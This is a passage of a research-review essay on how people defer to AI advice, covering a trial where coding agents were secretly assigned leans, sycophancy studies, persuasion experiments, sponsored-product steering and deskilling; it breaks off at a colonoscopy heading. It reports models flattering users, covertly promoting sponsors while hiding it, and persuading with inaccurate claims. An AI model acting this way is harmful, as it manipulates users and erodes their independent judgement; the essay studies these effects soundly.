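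Users' knowledge affects both what they tell the model and whether they can recognise a good suggestion among several. Medical training helps with both, but it also gives doctors first impressions that they may be slow to abandon. For untrained users, a clinic could have a nurse or a well-designed questionnaire collect the symptoms. Patients would still find it difficult to choose among the model's suggestions, so a single clear recommendation to seek urgent care may help them more than a list of possible conditions.

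Whether the doctor or the model gives an opinion first seems to matter less to the average score. The Stanford trial is the only one of these studies that varied the order, and it found a reliable difference only for the final diagnosis and next steps. The model tended to repeat the doctor's diagnoses, which suggests that order may have a larger effect on how independent the two opinions are.

Most of this evidence comes from a person's first hour with a system. With longer use, people may stop checking a model that has been right 500 times, or stop reading its alerts after dismissing 500 false alarms. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with continued use. They recommend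 starting and withdrawing the assistance at different times for different people. A hospital that did this could see whether its doctors use the model better after six months than on the first day, and how well they manage when it is switched off.

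## How far people adopt a model's view as their own

The doctors who consulted a model in these studies made the final decision on each case, but a person can make the final decision by just repeating the model's answer. On a judgement call, they have done this if they would have chosen differently given the opposite recommendation.

### How a suggestion can settle a choice

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the 10 and 45 among those who saw the 65.

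Experience does not reliably protect people from adopting a suggested view as their own. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years in the job valued houses after seeing listing prices that the researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents as much as they did undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

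Unlike a listing price, a model's suggestion comes with reasons. Someone who reads a clear argument and agrees with it may soon forget where it came from. This happened to the writer who called a partner's suggestion "a kind of my idea". People often can't tell what influenced them, even when no machine is involved. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason.

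Checking a suggestion also takes effort. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always finds an error if there is one, and each error found saves an hour. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above one in six. If the model is right 95% of the time, a check saves only three minutes on average, so a sensible person stops checking. Checking a judgement call means working out what would follow from the other option, and the person may do all that work only to find that there was no error.

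A model also influences which alternatives people consider, as with the shortlist of flats. An analyst who asks a model how to compare two groups of farms and gets one well-explained method may never think of another.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The farming experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues is the most direct test of whether experts adopt a model's view on judgement calls. The 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what difference an intervention made. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate how much the advisory programme had raised the farms' productivity, give a confidence interval and make a recommendation. The board wanted a gain of about 3–4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

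Because farms had joined the programme voluntarily, those that joined may have differed from the others from the start. Analysts can correct for this in more than one defensible way, so the choice of method was a judgement call.

Coin flips decided which option the agent favoured in each of the four choices of method and in the final recommendation, and the agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its assigned options. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the agent was not allowed to falsify data and had to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent's views.

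In ordinary work, a person and a model may agree because both noticed the same good reason. The coin flip rules out this explanation because chance alone decided what each agent favoured.

When choosing methods, analysts followed the agent 86% of the time, but this overstates its influence because some would have chosen the same option anyway. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, then in every 100 choices, the 14 that went against it came from analysts who would have made them whatever it favoured. Because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, about 14 other choices should have come from equally settled analysts whose agent happened to agree with them. That leaves 86 − 14 = 72 choices that would have changed if the coin had landed the other way, which matches the trial's main estimate of a 72-percentage-point effect. If some analysts did defy the agent, even more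 choices depended on the coin flip.

By this test, the agent's lean decided most of the choices of method, although a person had the last word on every one.

### How the method settled the recommendation

The trial does not clearly show whether the agent influenced the analysts' final recommendations. The agent's lean had an estimated effect of 17 points on that decision, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The analysts were also 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent favoured it, but this result could easily be due to chance too (p = 0.110). With only 50 participants, the trial could have missed real effects of this size.

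However, the earlier choices had already largely determined the recommendation. Suppose that enrolled farms produced 6% more per hectare, but only 1% more per unit of operating cost because they also spent more. The gain is above the board's threshold if the analyst measures success by yield per hectare, but below it if the analyst uses yield per unit of cost. Once the analyst has accepted one of these measures, the agent has little left to influence.

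The trial's results fit this account. The leans on the four choices of method predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Someone who wanted to change the recommendation could therefore have done so indirectly, by influencing the choice of measure, which looks like a technical detail. The researchers had not committed to this analysis in advance. The four leans can also combine in 16 ways, which left only about three analysts per combination, so a larger trial might find a weaker link.

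### Who spoke first

KIberblick reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet for the agent to overrule. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and on 39% of the decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The agent could change analysts' opinions as well as supply them. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. This estimate probably rests on few decisions, since the agent usually gave its view first.

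Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed every one of the agent's leans were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

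People who have to justify a choice normally give reasons for it and leave out how they came to think of them, so the 15% is not good evidence that analysts hid the agent's part or were unaware of it. An analyst who writes that yield per hectare is easier to compare between farms has answered the question properly. Almost half of the analysts also did not rate the recommendation as more their own, so many of them had some idea of the agent's part. The figure matters more to the people who read such reports, because a manager who relies on the written justification cannot tell whether the analyst weighed two options or heard the case for only one.

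### Limits of the trial, and the better work

The trial assigned leans only to AI agents, so it did not test whether a persuasive human colleague would have influenced the analysts just as much. It had only one task, which used artificial data about a fictional cooperative. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience. People care more about their choices when the farms are real and when they know the field. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started, which gives less protection against choosing an analysis to suit the results.

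The instruction to argue for one side may have made the agents more insistent than usual. But agents also favor some options without that instruction. When the researchers didn't assign an agent a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The trial does not show how hard such an agent would argue for its usual choices, or how often analysts would accept them.

IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent influenced people. A trial of this size could detect only large differences between groups, so expertise may still have a smaller effect.

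Other evidence suggests that expertise helps with a different problem, catching a model's errors. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same agent to complete a data-science test that a large US company sets for job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less of the test, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work. Such checks can catch an invalid solution, but when an agent recommends one of two defensible measures, there is no mistake to find, so an expert who reviews the work for errors will approve it.

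The agents also seem to have made the work much better technically. In the farming task, 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The people who worked without the agent were a self-selected group and may have been less skilled or less careful, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference the agent caused. Even if it caused only half, an analyst who refused to use an agent to protect their independence would make many more mistakes.

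A cooperative that hires an analyst who uses an AI agent may therefore get a sounder report that reflects less of the analyst's own judgement. Checking the report's quality shows that it is sounder, but not how much of the judgement was the analyst's.

### Cognitive surrender

Researchers can see what happens when the model is wrong by using questions with right answers. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people took an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

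Participants could consult an AI assistant, which hidden instructions made give right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others, at random. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, when the assistant was right, their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than that of people without it, and when it was wrong, about 15 points lower. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people who had consulted the assistant adopted its wrong answers more than 80% of the time. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

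Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a model's output with minimal scrutiny. In their second experiment they put people under time pressure, and in their third they paid people for right answers and told them how they had done. People still surrendered in both experiments. They did so more often if they trusted AI more, got less enjoyment from thinking or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability.

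Tri-System Theory adds a "System 3" to intuition and deliberation: artificial cognition outside the brain, which can support the other two or replace them. Unlike System 0, which filters information before a person starts to think, System 3 can also supply the answer, so the person doesn't have to think at all.

The experiments support the claim that people readily adopt answers, but they are weaker evidence for a third system. Someone who copied answers from a clever friend would show the same gains and losses, and few psychologists would count the friend as part of that person's cognition. Accuracy also doesn't measure how carefully people checked the answers. A person who carefully checked a wrong answer but missed the mistake would get the same score as one who copied it immediately.

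### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Those experiments measured whether participants were right or wrong, but not whether they said they didn't know. That was the main outcome in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that few people would remember and that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

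The table shows how often people declined to answer when no money was at stake.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 3: confidence ratings dropped | 32% | 2% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

The last row is the most relevant to proactive models because advice that participants had not asked for almost eliminated "I don't know" answers.

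Without money at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. If the model had only given wrong answers to people who didn't know the right ones, the number of right answers would not have fallen. Some people must therefore have accepted the model's wrong answer in place of a right one they already had or would have reached themselves. People with AI had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

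Later experiments also tested the effect of paying people 10 cents for a right answer and taking away 10 cents for a wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know". On those terms, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the third experiment, people without AI declined 41% of the questions, got 27% right and got 32% wrong, which works out to an average loss of about 3 cents over six questions. People with AI declined 8%, got 16% right and got 76% wrong, for an average loss of about 36 cents. Both groups would have done better on average by declining every question.

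Having money at stake made people more careful. In the third experiment, people who had AI and money at stake asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those who had AI but no money at stake, and they got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI affects people's willingness to use their own judgement more than their ability to use it. They had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people answered "I don't know", but none of the three experiments that tested this found that it did.

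These results are surprising because, in older research on advice, people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own view towards an adviser's. One possible reason is that most participants had no view of their own about the turtle's colour. A model also gives one definite answer, where a web search might show several that conflict. Such an answer may make people feel they know enough to reply.

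On judgement calls, the equivalent of declining to answer is recognising that the question is still open. Someone who can't decide between two cities may need another month or a visit. If a clear recommendation makes them feel ready to choose, they may stop deliberating too soon. The film experiments did not test this, so it is only a plausible extension of their result.

### Advice about people's own lives

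The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, has examined advice on choices people actually face. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 2,302 people, representative of the UK population, discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked them what they had done about the advice.

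Of those who received advice, 75% reported following it. People followed it more often when the model had detailed information about them. The conversations improved well-being for a while, but in the long run the advice had no more benefit than a casual conversation with the model.

The 75% shows that people act on such advice outside the laboratory, but it is weaker evidence of deference than the 86% in the farming trial. The study did not randomly assign GPT-4o's recommendations, so people told to exercise more or talk to their partner may already have meant to do so. People may also say they followed advice because they think the researchers want to hear it. To measure the model's influence on such choices, researchers would have to vary the advice at random, which raises ethical problems when the subject is someone's marriage.

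Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues varied an AI adviser's aims. Some of the 233 participants consulted a neutral adviser, and others consulted one with a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. They made imagined choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy and how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each choice had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best.

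Two advisers had the hidden aim, and one of them had also learned standard techniques of influence. They moved people's preferences towards the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points on the purchases and up to 20 on the emotional problems. On the emotional problems, 87.2% of people called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.5% for the adviser with only the hidden aim and 75.6% for the one that had also learned the techniques. How helpful an adviser seems is therefore a poor guide to whether it has served the person's interests.

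Participants had nothing at stake in an imagined fight, and people may resist more when the friend is real. The researchers also decided which options were inferior. That is reasonable for a fictional fitness tracker but more debatable for venting about a friend, which some people may have good reasons to do.

### When following the model is reasonable

People in these experiments may have been acting sensibly, even though the findings can make them look gullible. Current models usually answer factual questions correctly, so trusting them is a good habit. But the film experiments used questions that the model almost always got wrong, and Shaw and Nave's assistant gave wrong answers on purpose. People who trusted the model under these conditions would do badly even if their choice to trust it was reasonable.

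Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational. They made the advice unreliable so that if people stopped saying "I don't know", nobody could explain it as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This lets them isolate the effect of having an answer available, but not measure how often that effect does harm. They did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If people do, most of them will be replacing ignorance with a correct answer.

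Shaw and Nave's own figures support the more favourable reading. If accuracy rises by 25 points when the assistant is right and falls by 15 when it is wrong, access to an assistant that is right with probability p changes accuracy by

25p − 15(1 − p) percentage points

An assistant raises accuracy overall whenever it is right more than 37.5% of the time (15/40). One that was right 95% of the time would raise accuracy by 23 points. The calculation assumes that people would respond the same way to a more reliable assistant, though they might well follow it even more. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that in many cases it can be good to stop thinking and let AI answer, but he excludes high-stakes uses such as health care and education.

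Adopting a model's view is harder to defend when people have reason to doubt it. People rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 in answers that were right about one time in ten, which would lead them to act when they should look further. They did better with even 10 cents at stake, which suggests that they had some sense of which answers to doubt but had not used it. But checking a usually correct model on every question wastes a great deal of time.

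### Why a good record does not settle a judgement call

This defence of following a model depends on its record of right answers. An analyst who has seen an agent write correct code for months has good reason to trust its code. That record gives little reason to let the agent choose between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost, since neither choice is an error. In the farming trial, a coin toss decided which measure the agent leaned towards, so the analysts who followed it gained no information about which measure suited the cooperative.

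The analysts could not know about the coin. They might reasonably have assumed that the agent's view reflected common practice among economists, as an ordinary agent's view may. Many judgement calls also have a factual part. For example, an agent may be better than a person at judging how reliable the farms' cost records are, which affects whether to use them. An analyst can defer on that part with good reason, but only the cooperative's members can say whether it cares more about getting the most from its land or from its money.

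A second defence, that following a lean does no harm if both options are acceptable, holds for many small choices, and nobody has time to deliberate over all of them. But several acceptable choices can add up to very different outcomes. In the trial, they largely determined whether farmers would keep or lose a service. If many analysts use the same agent, its usual choices may also prevail in all their reports, and none of them would notice this from their own work.

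The best defence of adopting a model's view is that people normally make up their minds by listening to good arguments. An analyst who adopts yield per hectare after hearing a convincing case for it has not obviously given up anything. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or simply went along. But other analysts were assigned by coin toss to hear the case for the opposite measure, and most of them adopted that. If each argument convinces most of the people who hear only that one, being convinced shows little about how an analyst would choose after hearing both.

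Turner's standard for putting his name to an analysis is that he can explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. By this standard, an analyst can accept all of an agent's suggestions and still have made the decisions. An analyst who has seen that either way of weighting the farms leads to the same recommendation loses nothing by letting the agent choose. But if the other weighting would have reversed the recommendation and the analyst never found out, the agent's preference decided the recommendation.

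## Flattery, persuasion and uniformity in models' advice

In the farming trial, a coin toss decided which options each agent favoured. In ordinary use, a model may favour the user's existing view, what its operator told it to promote, or an option it recommends to almost everyone. Users who defer to the advice usually can't tell which of these they are following.

### Why models flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and training can produce it without anyone intending it. Developers commonly collect people's ratings of replies, train one model to predict those ratings, and then train another to write replies that get high predicted ratings. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer a reply that takes their side in a quarrel. A model trained only to maximise the predicted rating would take the user's side every time, so training can amplify a slight preference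 among raters.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often 11 leading models endorse what users have done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. In an example quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable", while the most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home.

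Agreement from such a model is weak evidence that the user is right. Suppose the model agrees with 90% of users who are right and 51% of those who are wrong. A user who initially sees a 50% chance of being right should raise that estimate only to about 64% when the model agrees (90/141). If a friend agreed with 90% of people who are right and 10% of those who are wrong, the friend's agreement would raise the estimate to 90%.

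Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined being in one of the forum quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical model. The flattering model endorsed users about as often as commercial systems do.

| Effect of flattering replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined quarrels | Real quarrels |
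|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 43–62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21–28% lower | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the difference.

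The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The figures therefore don't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. In the real quarrels, nobody heard the other side, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The results do show that the model's stance changed how people judged their own conduct.

People also rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to return to the model that wrote them. If developers train models on such ratings, they will reward flattery. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect.

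### What makes a model persuasive

Flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, while persuasion can push them towards a view that someone else has chosen. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 models to argue for set positions on 707 political issues. The 76,977 UK participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much various changes added to a model's effect on opinion.

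| Change to the model | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size but trained differently afterwards | 3.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry about AI persuasion, therefore mattered much less than the model's training and instructions. Small models can also be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies from a small open model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's.

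The changes that made models more persuasive worked mostly by increasing the number of factual claims they made. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but accuracy fell as models made more claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions.

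The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive version therefore made between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation. Inaccuracy does not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling a model to make things up did not increase its effect.

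People are poor at noticing such errors. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims in a conversation and people's sense that their partner had lied. In the same experiments, AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it, so most of its advantage seems to come from how much information it provides.

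This matters for decisions outside politics too. The agents in the farming trial were also told to argue for one side. In a few seconds, a model can list 20 reasons for moving to another city. That list may make moving look better supported than staying, even if the model could just as easily write an equally long list for staying.

### From changed opinions to changed choices

Measuring how much a model changes people's opinions does not show how much it will change their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both among 14,779 UK adults. Talking to a persuasive model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. However, the versions of the model that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. Of eight strategies,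 instructing the model to use information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign.

One explanation is that the effects on opinions and on signatures occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A model can therefore get people to act without changing their minds. The experiments compared only 15 versions of the model in one case and eight in the other, so they could have missed a modest link between opinions and actions.

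The 2026 persuasion study found a similar result with real money, when people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But after five to ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers found no effect on a new decision to give.

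These studies are weak evidence about how far a model could change a decision such as where to live, because the researchers paid everyone to take part, and signing a petition or giving away a few pence are small commitments. But a short-lived effect can matter if the person makes a lasting commitment before it fades. Someone who signs an employment contract on Friday may still be bound by it after they stop finding the argument for signing persuasive.

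### Steering people towards sponsors

A company that earns money from what users buy has a reason to influence their choices. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). In the same month, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro began testing how far a shopping assistant could steer people (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026). They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue, using either a search page or an assistant running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

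| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. When the assistant promoted books openly but without labels, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias. Labels helped people identify the sponsored books but did not clearly reduce how often they chose them.

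Placing sponsored books first had little effect, so the steering came mostly from what the assistant wrote. It described sponsored books at greater length and raised doubts about the others. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant expressed more doubt about the alternatives. A user who checks every claim about the recommended book could miss this, because the bias is partly in what the assistant leaves out about the other books.

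The readers may not have lost much. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably as suitable on average as the others. People steered to a sponsored book were about as likely as anyone else to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. When they learned about the promotion, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points.

Sponsors may pay to promote products that are worse value. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The instructions only encouraged the models to favour the sponsor, but 18 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate varied from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, so developers can apparently reduce it.

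Wu and colleagues tested models without users, and Salvi and colleagues tested users choosing among products of similar value. Neither experiment shows how many people would buy a much worse product on a model's advice, or that ChatGPT's advertisements affect its answers. An advertisement kept separate from the answer would be closer to listing sponsored books first, which hardly changed what people chose.

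*Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in 12 models. The result is plausible because a table puts the two prices side by side, but this defence helps only users who think to ask for one.

### When ten analysts share one adviser

A model can also influence people without flattering them or serving a sponsor. If many people consult the same model, its advice may sway them all in the same direction, and their judgements would then no longer be independent.

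Suppose a ministry asks ten analysts whether to measure a farm programme by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of cost, and at least nine choose the same measure. If the analysts worked independently and each was equally likely to choose either measure, such agreement would happen about 2% of the time (22/1,024), so the ministry could reasonably conclude that the analysts had found a good reason to prefer one measure.

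Now suppose that all ten consult a model that leans towards yield per hectare, and each follows it with a probability of 86%, the rate in the farming trial. At least nine of them will choose that measure about 58% of the time, even if neither measure is better. The ministry learns little from their signatures beyond which measure the model favoured.

Statisticians can express this loss as an effective number of independent opinions:

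n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of analysts and ρ is the correlation between any two analysts' choices. If the model could as easily have favoured the opposite choice, ρ is (0.86 − 0.14)², or about 0.52. Ten analysts are then equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.52), or about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, since even a thousand would be equivalent to only 1.9.

The example assumes that the model consistently leans one way, as the agents in the farming trial did when nobody assigned them a side. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found a different kind of rigidity in a simple game. Three models repeatedly chose between two planets, X and Y, which were equally likely to hold gold. They almost always started with X, the first one listed. With the least random settings, they chose one planet at least 80% of the time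 in 90% or more of the games. People playing the same game split their choices about evenly.

But early luck affected which planet the models stuck with, so they did not all settle on the same one. The game shows that a trivial cue can lead to a firm preference, but not that every user would receive the same advice. It used older models that could answer only with a single letter, and no human acted on their advice.

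Shared tools are already common in some research. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, conducted in February and March. Only 20% regularly used coding agents, but 86% of those users, or about 17% of everyone surveyed, used Claude Code. 39% of economists used a coding agent. Anthropic warns that AI's "distinctive analytical choices" could affect how people understand the economy and society.

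The survey did not measure whether researchers' methods had become more alike. It also recruited people by offering access to Claude, so Claude's share may be lower among social scientists in general. But agreement between published studies is a common reason to believe a finding, and if two teams let the same agent choose their method, the second study is a weaker check on the first than it appears.

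Uniformity also has advantages. The 208 judges who gave the same hypothetical defendants very different sentences would have treated them more equally if they had shared an adviser. Analysts also shared textbooks, teachers and default software settings long before language models. A shared bias does most harm where people rely on separate opinions to catch mistakes, as they do in research, juries and second medical opinions.

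### Conversations in which users handed over their judgement

Experiments show how models can affect people's judgement, but not how often this happens in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values.

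One Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then rated each kind of risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What the user may hand over | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The model confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% |
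| Value judgements | The user trusts only the model's ethical guidance | 0.01–0.1% |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.01–0.1% |

These rates are low, but on a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them, and users appeared to send them unchanged. Models most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought.

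The ratings describe a risk, and someone who asks a model to write a difficult message may be happy with the result. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message and wrote "it wasn't me". They found that users acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and took actions that didn't reflect their values in 0.018%. The true figures are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never tell the model.

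More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but on a four-level scale, the model could still have rated many moderate cases as severe, or the reverse. The exact rates are therefore less certain than the difference between personal and technical topics. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, Claude's developer.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some people may want to defer. Users also rate the advice before they know how it turns out. Either way, training a model on these ratings may strengthen the behaviour, as with flattery.

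### False beliefs corrected, and the human alternative

Models can also persuade people with accurate claims and leave them better informed. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated all but one as true.

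This is good evidence that people can benefit from a model that disagrees with them. But the benefit depends on which side the model argues for. The researchers had told this model to argue against the conspiracy theories, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which AI persuaded people to adopt such theories. On a judgement call, there is no false belief to correct, so a persuasive model only moves people from one defensible answer to another.

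Human advisers have biases too. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent people posing as clients to financial advisers. The advisers often encouraged clients' mistaken ideas, such as chasing funds that had recently done well, and recommended funds with higher fees even to clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. In one of the experiments on flattery, people were just as susceptible to it when they thought a human had written the reply as when they thought an AI had. The forum that Cheng and colleagues used for comparison consists of strangers, who have little to lose by being blunt, whereas a close friend might take the user's side far more often.

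A model's flattery is therefore not enough reason to prefer a human adviser. It is easier to get a second opinion from people, however, because two friends or two financial advisers are likely to have different biases, while a second conversation with the same model may repeat the first. But a developer can test a model on thousands of quarrels before releasing it and retrain it if it flatters too much. Some developers also have rules against manipulating users, though following them may mean releasing a model that users rate less highly.

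## What reliance does to a person's own skill

People who take a model's advice need some skill to notice when the advice is flattering, promotional or wrong. Regular use of the model may weaken that skill. This matters most for augmentation, which relies on a person to catch errors. The reviewer in the earlier example corrects 40% of a model's wrong answers and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, this review raises accuracy to 84%. If long reliance on the model halves the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80, the same as the model's accuracy without review.

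Reliance can affect skill in three ways. An experienced doctor may lose an ability, which is called deskilling. A trainee may never acquire it, which Xu and colleagues call "never-skilling". Or someone may keep the ability but stop making the effort to use it. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring the "skilling effect", the difference in results between people who lose a tool after using it for some time and people who never had it. This comparison can reveal harm but not its cause. A radiologist who has forgotten what a small tumour looks like may miss the same tumours as one who has stopped looking carefully, but only the first needs retraining.

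### Experienced doctors and colonoscopy

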